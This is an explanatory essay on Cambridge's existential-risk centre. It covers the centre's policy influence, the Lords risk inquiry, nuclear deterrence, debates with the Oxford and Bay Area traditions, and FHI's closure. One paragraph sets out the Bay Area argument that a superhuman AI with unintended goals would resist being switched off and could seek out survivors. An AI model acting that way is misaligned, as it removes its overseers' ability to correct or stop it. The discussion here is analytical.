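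When the western Roman Empire fell, Constantinople still had a government, libraries and trade. The survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no functioning neighbour, and less coal and oil within easy reach than earlier generations had. They would also have books that explain germs and electricity, and ruined cities full of already refined steel and copper, but nobody knows whether these advantages would outweigh the disadvantages.

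## Nuclear weapons and advice to governments

A worldwide collapse would be much easier to prevent than to recover from, and governments hold most of the means of preventing one. The centre's researchers have tried to influence governments by helping to set up a group in Parliament, sending advice to ministers, running workshops with government scientists and contributing to United Nations talks on autonomous and biological weapons. Some have worked inside government agencies, where, according to Feder, they passed on findings about arms control and online regulation.

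The fullest account of the early results is *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. British funding bodies use the framework to grade universities' research, and better grades bring more funding. Universities choose and write their own case studies, so Cambridge had an incentive to describe the centre's influence as generously as the evidence allowed.

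| What Cambridge claimed | Evidence it cited | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's research led to a parliamentary group on future generations | Statement from the group's coordinator | Whether somebody else would have started one |
| The centre's work inspired a campaign for a Future Generations Bill | Statement from the peer who led the campaign | Whether the campaign would change policy |
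| OpenAI and others took more care over publishing AI research | Statement from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI | Whether OpenAI would have done so anyway |
| The centre had a "significant influence" on a European Commission white paper on AI | The centre's own advice to the Commission | Whether the Commission followed it |
| The centre inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | Statement from a professor at Tampere University | What officials themselves would say |
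| A Vatican workshop helped to inform the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment | The encyclical | How much the Pope took from the workshop |

The Vatican claim is the oddest, because it is hard to see what the centre added. Partha Dasgupta helped to organise the workshop in May 2014 and urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change, but he was already an eminent economist, and the centre had no research staff at the time.

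The claim about OpenAI is more plausible. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested withholding some results. A year later, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and members of the centre then worked with the Partnership on AI on a longer report about publication. But OpenAI employees and members of the centre had both helped write the 2018 report, so the company may have been following its own staff's advice.

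### The parliamentary group and the bill

An All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) is an informal club of MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest. It cannot make law or summon witnesses. Cambridge wrote in the case study that the centre's researchers created the APPG for Future Generations after a 2018 paper recommended it. CSER (2018) credited Cambridge students with setting up the group in October 2017, after a research project on how other countries represent future generations. The two accounts may describe the same people, since one of the paper's authors was a doctoral student and an affiliate of the centre. But the case study gives the centre a larger part than the earlier account does.

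The group grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, by a former staff member writing as weeatquince (2025), reports that by 2023 the group depended on one full-time employee. She had to leave in early 2024 because of a family emergency, the group had no money to replace her, and it lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed its events in November 2025. An inquiry into long-term policymaking, which the group had launched with the centre in 2019, was still unpublished.

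The bill did not become law. Lord Bird, who founded the Big Issue magazine, introduced the first version in October 2019. Later versions would have created a Commission for Future Generations and required a minister in every department to consider people not yet born. In *We must look to the long-term*, Charalambous, the chair of the parliamentary group, counted seventy MPs who had expressed support, including the prime minister. That was about one MP in nine, and expressing support did not commit them to anything.

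The Lords passed the bill in February 2022, and it reached the Commons on 8 February, according to UK Parliament (2022), but it went no further. Lord Bird introduced it again that summer, but that version also lapsed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*. Bills like this rarely pass unless the government gives them time for debate. Lord Bird had told Cambridge that his campaign would never have started without the centre. If so, the centre can claim some credit for a campaign that got a bill through the Lords but did not change the law.

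weeatquince also tried to measure the group's influence, using two numbers. "Attribution" is the group's share of all the outside work behind a change, and the shares of everyone involved add up to 100 per cent. "Counterfactual" is the probability that the change would not have happened without the group. Several organisations can each score highly on this second measure if the change needed all of them. For a new Lords committee on risk and a government promise to review its risk assessments, the group scored 50 per cent on attribution and 67 per cent on the counterfactual. For Scotland's plan to appoint a future generations commissioner, attribution fell from 95 to 45 per cent on a second look, because other organisations had kept up the pressure. The commissioner now seems unlikely to be appointed.

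These are one insider's guesses, but they are more useful than the claim that something "would not exist" without the centre, because they allow for other people's contributions. weeatquince also complains that policy organisations often count meetings and press mentions as impact. Cambridge similarly listed researchers' attendance at two invitation-only conferences as policy impact.

### Rees and the Lords inquiry

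The Lords committee came too late for the case study, but it is the better example of influence. Rees was one of its twelve members. The committee took evidence from 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and read a confidential version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's list of the worst dangers facing Britain.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, concluded that the government's system for assessing risk was too secretive and neglected unlikely disasters. Officials estimated how likely each danger was over only two years. A danger with a 1 per cent chance of striking each year has about a 2 per cent chance over two years but a 14 per cent chance over fifteen, so a short horizon makes it easy to put off preparing for it. Officials also treated dangers separately, although one can cause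 another. In 2017 the government expected a new infectious disease to kill up to 100 people in Britain, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000.

The members wanted officials to plan around consequences that many disasters share, such as a long power cut. This approach closely resembles the centre's way of classifying risks, but officials replied that they already used shared consequences to decide which general capabilities the country needed.

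In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted nine of the thirty recommendations outright. They agreed with eighteen "in principle", rejected two and left one to another review.

| Recommendation | Response in March 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks over five years, and some over fifteen | Up to five years where possible, but about two for most deliberate attacks | The public risk register now covers some risks over five years |
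| Create an independent office for preparedness, led by a chief risk officer | Consider it later | No new office; a head of resilience without statutory powers |
| Set a target for spending on resilience | Agreed in principle | No public change to spending rules by December 2025 |
| Renew the biological security strategy | Accepted, for publication in 2022 | Still unpublished in January 2023 |
| Make infrastructure operators publish audited plans for emergencies | Rejected | Under review |
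| Pay volunteers for work they miss in an emergency | Rejected | None |

The independent office mattered most to the centre. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had sent the government a briefing, CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, with Toby Ord of FHI and Angus Mercer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They proposed three "lines of defence", a model that banks use. Departments would manage their own risks, a chief risk officer would hold them to account, and an independent institute would check the whole system. For example, if the health department let its stock of masks run down, the risk officer could demand an explanation, and if the officer missed the problem, the institute could tell the public.

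Ministers worried that a new body might weaken the responsibility of the departments that manage risks. That can happen if officials come to see safety as somebody else's job. But a department that judges its own preparations has a reason to judge them leniently, and the government's answer did not solve that problem.

When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, called it "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees and said the government had accepted nearly all of it "in whole or in part" (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). That was true only because she counted many partial acceptances. Rees welcomed the head of resilience and a new training academy, but he still wanted the government to plan perhaps twenty years ahead and asked for an independent institute like the Climate Change Committee (Hansard, *Preparing for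 Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

Nobody can say how much of the change was due to Rees. The Cabinet Office said it had already identified many of the same improvements, and the Royal Academy of Engineering was reviewing the risk assessment at the same time. The need for change was also clearer after Covid-19 than any committee could have made it. The work is evidently unfinished, because the Lords appointed another committee on national resilience in January 2026. It is due to report by 30 November, according to Hazards Forum (2026).

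### Small steps towards disarmament

Nuclear weapons are a harder subject for a British research centre because nine governments have them and none wants to disarm first. Paul Ingram, who managed the centre's academic programme and is now a research affiliate, ran a nuclear policy think tank for twelve years. Since 2019 he has worked with the Swedish foreign ministry on the "Stepping Stones" approach.

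Ingram's approach starts from a deadlock in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The other countries complain that this has not happened, while the nuclear powers say the world is too dangerous for disarmament. Ingram looks for measures that a government could take without first trusting its rivals, such as promising not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. Each step should reduce the danger a little and make the next one easier.

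Sixteen countries without nuclear weapons took up the idea as the Stockholm Initiative. The centre's biography of Ingram calls the initiative a "glimmer of hope" for the treaty. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ingram said that it had partly succeeded in raising the issues and that governments had not yet carried out any of its proposals. The idea's weakness is that even a small step needs a nuclear power willing to take it.

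S. M. Amadae, the centre's director, argues in the University of Cambridge article on nuclear weapons that a new arms race has begun, with the United States, Russia and China all modernising their weapons and command systems. She particularly criticises Britain for bringing back B61-12 bombs, a move she says may breach the treaty. More broadly, she argues that a country that relies more on nuclear weapons will struggle to persuade others to do without them.

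The legal claim is disputable. The treaty bans nuclear powers from handing over their weapons or control of them, but NATO governments say the United States keeps control of its B61s in peacetime. Amadae also compares the bomb's maximum yield of 50 kilotons with 10 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. Most estimates for Hiroshima are closer to 15, which makes the new bomb over three times as powerful rather than five times.

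### The case for deterrence

Supporters of nuclear deterrence argue that a government will not start a major war if it expects the other side to destroy its cities in return. The centre invited one of them, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in Trump's first administration, to debate with Ingram and Amadae. According to CSER's *Strategic Stability and Management of Catastrophic Risk in a Highly Competitive World*, he argued that deterrence would continue to reduce the risk of war between great powers, and that it was irresponsible to wish away what powerful states want.

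Recent events have persuaded many people that he is right. Finland was firmly against nuclear weapons until Russia attacked Ukraine. Its president, Alexander Stubb, then campaigned on being open to nuclear sharing. Countries that disarmed would also still know how to build a bomb. In a crisis, rivals might race to rebuild, and the first to finish would have a strong reason to strike before the other caught up.

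Suppose, with invented figures, that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2 per cent chance each year of a great-power war that killed 50 million people, and that the weapons reduce that chance to 0.5 per cent. They would prevent an average of 750,000 deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill two billion people, the weapons would save lives on average only if the chance of nuclear war stayed below about 0.04 per cent a year, or one in 2,700.

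We cannot tell from history whether the real chance is that low. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but by the statistical rule for events that have not happened, the yearly chance could still be as high as 3 in 81, or 3.7 per cent, which would be about a hundred times too high. The long absence of another world war is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the chance of such a war were 2 per cent a year, the world would still have about a one in five chance of avoiding one for 81 years by luck.

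Ford and Ingram both want disarmament to resume, and neither expects nuclear weapons to disappear soon. Ford thinks relations between the powers must improve first, while Ingram hopes that small steps will improve them.

### Generals, computers and citizens

Deterrence assumes that leaders will make sensible decisions in a crisis. Amadae, who co-wrote a study of AI and nuclear risk for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, doubts that they will if they have only minutes to decide and an AI system is advising them. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This only partly addresses her worry, because a frightened president who follows a computer's advice has still formally made the decision. AI might also help by recognising a false alarm. Giving leaders more time, for instance by taking missiles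 off high alert, would be safer and would also help when the bad advice came from people.

The centre has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae told Feder that the aim was to show the leaders how easily they could make choices that increase the risk of conflict. She said it was "eye-opening" how easy it was to persuade them to buy more types of weapons.

The exercise illustrates a familiar trap in which one country buys missiles to feel safer, its neighbour feels threatened and buys some too, and both end up poorer and in more danger. But Amadae did not say how many officers took part, what the rules were or whether anyone played a version without the persuasion. A supporter of deterrence might also argue that buying missiles was the right choice if the imaginary enemy was arming. The story is weak evidence of how military leaders behave in general, though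 it is a good reason to repeat the exercise with a comparison group.

Amadae also wants the public to have more say, which is the purpose of *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, the free textbook the centre launched with the University of Helsinki in May 2026. The book and its accompanying course cover alliances, possible cyberattacks on warhead facilities and the case for democratic debate about the weapons. Amadae says many of the researchers and arms control experts who understood the subject have died, and that her generation has to pass on what they knew.

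## Disagreement with the Oxford and Bay Area approaches

Amadae wants the public to have more say over nuclear weapons, and Luke Kemp had already made a similar demand of his own field, the study of existential risk. In December 2021 he and Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI in Oxford, posted *Democratising Risk*, which argued that a small group with unusual values had too much influence over the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021) directed most of their criticism at ideas that Bostrom had developed at Oxford.

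### The Oxford arithmetic

Bostrom made his best-known case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He asked how many people might live in the future if nothing went badly wrong. Leaving out space settlement and minds that run on computers, he used a figure of 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. A population of a billion, each living for a hundred years, would reach that total in a billion years. He then considered an action that cuts the risk of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point:

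10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The action is worth 100 million lives "in expectation", meaning the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability. On this reasoning, a donor should prefer it to saving a million people for certain. The argument depends on the longtermist premise that future lives count as much as present ones, and on the premise that more good lives are better than fewer. Bostrom drew a rule from it called "maxipok", which is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

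In the blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates of this kind are inflated, in part because they assume that humanity will be safe once the present danger has passed. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century carried the same risk, humanity could expect to last only five more centuries on average after surviving this one. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 50 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶.

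The table shows how much this matters if the same tiny cut in risk costs an imaginary £1 billion.

| Lives counted | Number at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80 | £12.5 million |
| Later generations, with a one-in-six risk every century | 50 billion | 500 | £2 million |
| Bostrom's future on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 100 million | £10 |

A health minister would probably reject the project on the figures in the first row, but on those in the last row it would be better value than any other project in history. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a long safe period after the present danger. Ord calls this "existential security" and thinks humanity could reach it, but nobody knows whether it can.

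Another problem is that no one can measure a change in probability of one millionth of a percentage point, so almost any project with a good story could claim to have achieved it. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a vast number of happy days in return for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, by this calculation the victim should still hand over the wallet.

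Researchers who use expected value often reply that the risks they work on are not tiny. Cremer and Kemp object that this helps only with risks like AI, and only if the estimates are reliable. They are right, but when a risk is not tiny, the case for working on it often doesn't need enormous numbers of future lives. A 1 per cent risk of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths among people alive now, which is reason enough to work on it. The stronger claim that preventing extinction should come before nearly everything else does depend on counting future lives.

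### Why the Bay Area puts AI first

People in the Bay Area disagree about AI at least as much as Oxford and Cambridge do. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three groups' visions of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley presents AI mainly as a threat to human survival and wants countries to coordinate against it. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen think growth is the source of everything good and fear stagnation and regulation. DAIR, a research institute critical of the big AI companies, rejects both visions and wants to redistribute power.

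Here, "the Bay Area approach" means something close to MIRI's. Its supporters argue that most disasters leave survivors. A virus may never reach a remote island, and the sky clears after a nuclear winter. An AI system far more capable than people, with goals they did not intend, could look for the survivors. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve its goals afterwards. People might therefore get no second chance. But a safe system of the same power could help to cure diseases and develop clean energy, so success with AI would reduce several other risks too.

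Ord shares much of this view. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as focusing on an AI system that seizes control because he considers it "the most plausible existential risk from AI". He adds that experts disagree. The same post mentions systems that do harm without having any aims, such as by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers, which is closer to what Amadae studies.

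This is a good argument for taking AI very seriously, but it justifies ranking AI above all other risks only if such systems are likely to be built fairly soon, are hard to make safe and can overcome whatever people do to stop them. The Cambridge centre's researchers mostly accept that this could happen, but spend more of their time on ways AI could cause a catastrophe well short of that.

### The "techno-utopian approach"

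Cremer and Kemp call the tradition that began with Bostrom the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to become something more than human. Total utilitarians think the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people improves it. Together, the three beliefs imply that failing to develop technology fully would itself be a disaster.

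Suppose that humanity lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never gets far beyond today's technology. Under the definition in Bostrom's 2013 paper, this would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently "plateaued" before reaching technological maturity. Most people would surely find it odd to put this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Bostrom could answer that outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but that is not enough to defend a definition that includes a billion good years among the worst outcomes.

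Some reviewers of the paper said that there was no such approach, or that it did not dominate the field. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an "ideal type", a simplified picture that few people match exactly. To show its influence, they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, against 24 for the 2018 paper on boring apocalypses. These totals exaggerate the gap because Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer. Per year since publication, they had collected about five times as many citations each, rather than the twenty-odd times that the totals suggest. Citing a paper also doesn't mean agreeing with it, and *Democratising Risk* itself cites both of Bostrom's. But five times is still a large lead, and the field's most popular books share much of his outlook.

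Ord defines existential catastrophe more openly than Bostrom does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without saying exactly what that potential is. He argues that people should first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what kind of future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential before deciding what it consists of. A world that permanently gave up industry would lose its potential according to some people and fulfil it according to others.

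The objection applies to everything except extinction, which would leave no one to reflect on anything. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and propose that researchers study the causes of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of what makes a future good. That would be an improvement, because a volcanologist should not have to settle whether it is good to create more people before working out how ash spreads. But the field would still depend on values, because somebody has to decide whether to fund research on the war or the virus in the earlier example, and the researchers there ranked the two differently even though they agreed on every fact about them.

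### Could people just stop?

If new technology is the main source of danger, the obvious remedy is to stop developing the dangerous kinds. Cremer and Kemp complain that Bostrom, Ord and others usually dismiss this as impossible or undesirable. Those writers instead favour "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down risky ones so that the protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict decades ahead which inventions will be dangerous, and see no evidence that such fine adjustments would be easier than a ban.

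They also notice that people in the field are willing to call for a halt to dangerous virus experiments but not to AI research. They suspect this is because AI is part of the future that techno-utopians want, while nobody hopes for more transmissible flu. This is one of the best points in the paper, but a more mundane explanation is that a few laboratories did the flu experiments and made no money from them, while many large companies expect to get rich from AI.

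Their example of successful restraint has the same weakness. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty then banned the military use of weather modification. Research seems to have declined afterwards, but weather modification barely worked, and governments give up such weapons more easily.

The criticism was fairer in 2021 than it is now. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that even someone who cares only about settling the universe should want to develop AI slowly. Accelerationists say that humanity loses a galaxy it could have reached with each year of delay. But if a billion galaxies were within reach, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million of them, enough to justify a very long wait. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was also calling for slower progress.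 Techno-utopian values can evidently support caution, although companies with a product to sell may still not act on it.

### Unrepresentative researchers

Cremer and Kemp offer two surveys as evidence that the approach's values are rare. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. A survey of transhumanists is weak evidence about who studied existential risk fourteen years later, and the paper has no similar figures for the field itself.

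The field was clearly narrow, as its main centres were at Oxford, at Cambridge and in the Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp belonged to two of the three. They admit that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when so much depends on the answer, and that varied groups make better judgements.

A varied group can make a better estimate than a group of experts, even when each of its members is less accurate. If the true value of a quantity is 20, four experts with the same training might all estimate it at 10, while four people from different backgrounds say 5, 8, 33 and 36. Each of those four is further from the truth than the experts, but their average is 20.5 because their errors lie in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. Averaging would not have helped if all four had ignored the same danger because none of them had ever seen it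 happen. A more varied field would probably find more of its own mistakes, but only if the newcomers differ in what they know and not just in how they look.

### A few rich donors

The same paper lists the field's funders. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to FHI and $55 million to set up a centre on security and new technology in Washington. It had also given $196 million for work on the risks of AI, about twice its total for biosecurity and pandemics. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, had written a series of essays that Cremer and Kemp thought close to techno-utopianism.

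None of this proves that donors paid researchers to reach particular conclusions. A foundation that believes AI is the greatest danger will fund people who agree, and those people may have agreed already. The harm comes later, when students choosing a thesis notice that one subject has far more funding than another. After ten years, the field has many experts on the better-funded subject, and their number makes it look more important.

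Reliance on a few donors also makes a field fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, money promised by its founder, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, disappeared. The Cambridge centre was in a somewhat better position than its counterparts because Templeton, which has no particular connection with effective altruism, had paid for much of its work.

### Surveillance and emergency powers

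Governments have often used fear to take powers they then keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act supported surveillance for years. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp call this habit the "stomp reflex" and argue that the threat of extinction would be the best excuse of all for taking such powers. They cite a study in which natural disasters killed more people where leaders used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That is suggestive, but badly prepared governments may both lose more lives and rely more on emergency powers.

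Their main example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a technology so destructive and easy to use that any angry person could devastate civilisation. One way to survive it would be to make everybody wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for signs of danger and sent in drones or police. In the discussion that followed the paper, one reader called this treatment of Bostrom "very uncharitable". Bostrom had said only what might be necessary if such a technology appeared, and had described at length how the same system could help a dictator.

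Cremer answered that the proposal should be judged by how powerful readers would interpret it. Bostrom had published his article in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications, and a popular version said that people with influence over policing should consider fundamental changes. The paper understates how conditional Bostrom's argument is, although a footnote acknowledges that some people would read his proposal as speculation. But it is fair to discuss his thought experiment as policy, because he added policy implications to it.

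Another commenter pointed out a difficulty for the critics. The United States, China and Russia would be unlikely to all give up a valuable technology without global coordination, which somebody would have to enforce. This does not make a ban impossible, since the work on computing power suggests that inspectors could watch large data centres without putting individuals under surveillance. It is much harder to see how a ban on a pathogen that someone could make in a garage would work without a lot of surveillance.

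### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp want a more varied group of researchers, surveys of what people around the world hope for, and citizens' assemblies to consider proposals before governments adopt them. They think such assemblies would block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion people for a slightly better chance of settling other galaxies.

Representation may matter less than they suggest on the question of extinction itself, though, because nearly every moral tradition opposes extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher they cite, thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, even if it does no wrong to people who are never born. She and Bostrom could both support the same asteroid defences, and would disagree only when the defences competed for money with, say, malaria nets.

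Expert advice is not tyranny either. The Lords committee on which Rees sat asked for an independent office for preparedness, and ministers put it off. Voters could not remove Rees, but he had no power to impose anything, and they could remove the ministers who made the decision. Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers in the field were deliberately seeking influence and had already got existential risk into a report by the UN secretary-general. This is more a reason to publish their advice, as the Lords committee did, than to make them wait for an assembly.

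Participation could also draw attention away from unlikely disasters. Huw Price, the centre's co-founder, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and that people often forget this when they debate AI in public. If a danger has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everybody this century, a voter with fifty years to live has about a one in 2,000 chance of dying from it, which may well seem less urgent than the state of the hospitals. Across the whole population, the same danger amounts to eight million expected deaths, and the people who would have been born later cannot vote.

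Some evidence supports the paper's view. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended stronger action than their governments were taking, and people are often more cautious than experts about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But the public has heard a great deal about all of these subjects. An assembly on enhanced viruses would depend on what its expert advisers told it, so whoever chose them would have much of the influence.

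If an epidemic doubled every three days, cases would grow more than six hundredfold during four weeks of deliberation. Assemblies would therefore be most useful before an emergency, when they could decide which powers a government may use, for how long, and who can end them. This would address much of the worry about the stomp reflex without slowing the response.

### How people received the paper

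Cremer described the paper's history in a post on the EA Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She and Kemp had written 28 versions and shown drafts to more than twenty reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree. Many reviewers were helpful, but others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend donors. Cremer did not know whether the fears about money were justified. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

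Several funders answered within days. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for more criticism. Another grant-maker promised such work would not be a "black mark" in his decisions, and a third said whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These promises are good evidence that the funders did not want to punish critics, but they are less useful to people who had already decided to keep quiet.

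The most popular criticism of the paper was that it covered too much and ignored its opponents' best replies. One reader asked how more than twenty reviewers could have failed to supply a single argument for differential technological development. Cremer said there were such arguments but little peer-reviewed evidence, and that she and Kemp had meant the paper as something like a research agenda. This is a fair defence of the paper's breadth, but a weaker defence of calling the case for a policy "unclear" without saying what the case is.

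The paper, one of the best-known attacks on the Oxford approach, had an Oxford author as well as a Cambridge one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had led the Cambridge centre and was a senior colleague of the Cambridge author, was among those who criticised a draft. According to Cremer, he called it polemical and advised the authors to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. He replied in the same discussion that he had not read the final version, which he imagined was much better.

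SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted the paper in the centre's 2024 anthology, where Cremer and Kemp added a sharper summary. They wrote that the techno-utopian approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

### Whose humanity?

Hobson and Olaf Corry took the argument about power further in the journal *Global Policy* in 2023. They asked whether "existential security" would produce collective action against global threats, or whether it would weaken ordinary politics and let powerful states present their own interests as humanity's. Suppose a rich country sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to save humanity from warming, and the rains then failed in a poorer country. The first government might sincerely believe that it had acted for everybody. Hobson and Corry's argument shows why the second country should take part in the decision, though it does not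 show that the spraying would be wrong.

Beard has taken a gentler approach to inclusion. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) included people from the Red Cross and from universities in Australia and Germany, alongside people from Cambridge, Oxford and London. Humanitarian workers know things about disasters that philosophers don't, such as which promised aid actually arrives. However, most of the group still came from rich countries, and including more people as authors does not give anyone a vote on policy.

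Beard also writes about "existential hope", the chance of events that would make the future much better. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined the phrase at Oxford in 2015. People agree far more readily about which futures would be terrible than about which would be wonderful, so the question of inclusion is harder to avoid when discussing hope.

Some outside critics think the whole field is too narrow, and the Cambridge centre is open to much of the same criticism. In *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom dates human-made existential risk from the invention of nuclear weapons, which leaves out the colonial genocides that destroyed whole peoples. The centre's broader wording does not obviously include those genocides either, because it refers to human extinction and the worldwide collapse of civilisation.

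This omission looks worse given how many people died. By some estimates, the diseases, wars and enslavement that followed Columbus killed about a tenth of the world's population in little more than a century. That would meet the benchmark for a global catastrophe that the centre's researchers proposed in 2025. It is also one of the few catastrophes on that scale that people can study, and the survivors' descendants may have as much to say about recovery as the historians of Rome.

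### The three traditions compared

| | Cambridge | Oxford | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Extinction, and also collapse and mass death | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Loss of control over advanced AI |
| Methods | Horizon scans, history, studies of vulnerable systems | Moral philosophy, probability, expected value | Technical research on AI, forecasting |
| Who should decide | Governments with expert advice; Kemp and some others want citizens' assemblies | Governments and experts now; for Ord, everyone in a Long Reflection later | AI developers and governments, perhaps through a treaty |
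| Organisation | University centre with many disciplines and short grants | Philosophy-led university institute with large donors | Independent charities and companies |

These tendencies have many exceptions. The clearest difference is in the harm feared. Rees has put the chance of a collapse or worse by 2100 at one in two, three times Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe. The two men may not disagree, because Rees's estimate, unlike Ord's, includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

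The methods differ less than they appear to, because researchers from FHI and the centre had worked together on biological engineering, climate change and the misuse of AI. FHI had also helped set up the centre, and the two shared donors, including Musk and Open Philanthropy.

People within each place disagree about who should decide. Sundaram notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the study of existential risk has always had close links with scientists, through both their work and their worries. Scientists often see a danger first, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb did, but their careers depend on being allowed to continue their work.

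The centre's staff do not share one philosophy either. Price's rule about unlikely disasters is close to Bostrom's reasoning, though it does not depend on there being 10¹⁶ future people. Kemp thinks the field has paid too much attention to speculative hazards. Beard comes from the same philosophical tradition as the Oxford researchers, and discusses the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit's influence on the movement in *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Parfit thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Someone who agrees with him can still spend a career on famine and climate change, as part of finding out how the first war might end up killing everyone.

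### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after more than eighteen years. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money since 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. A lack of donors was evidently not the problem, since Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million over three years in 2018, much of it conditional on the institute finding people to hire.

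Cambridge lost its closest counterpart and a regular source of co-authors, though some collaboration continued. Sandberg, for example, contributed to the 2025 paper on systemic risk. Bostrom's and Ord's books are still in print, so the Oxford approach can now spread without an institute in Oxford. But fewer of the people who follow it now work alongside philosophers who might disagree with them. More of the influence has probably moved to the Bay Area's charities and AI companies, which would worsen the concentration that Cremer and Kemp complained about.

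The closure was also a warning to the Cambridge centre that even a famous institute with rich supporters could close if its university lost patience with it.

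## Conferences, teaching and the making of an academic field

An academic subject with its own degrees, textbooks and permanent posts can outlast any one director or donor. Oxford was able to close FHI, for example, but would find it much harder to get rid of philosophy. The Cambridge centre has been trying to turn the study of existential risk into such a subject since at least 2016, when it held the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk.

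### Six conferences

| Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Clare College | AI; damage to the environment; bioengineering |
| April 2018 | Jesus College | Problems in studying extreme risks |
| November 2020 | Online | Rees's *Our Final Century* and what researchers had learned since |
| April 2022 | Jesus College | Future risks; real catastrophes; global solutions |
| September 2024 | Central Cambridge | New technology; systemic risk; resilience; governance between states; history |
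| September 2026 (as planned) | Magdalene College | Climate; AI; nuclear weapons; pandemics |

The first conference spent a day on each of its three subjects. According to CSER's *CCCR 2016*, it aimed to bring together what Jaan Tallinn called the "xrisk ecosystem" and work out where people should direct their efforts. CRASSH (2016) published a call for papers from graduate students and early- and mid-career researchers.

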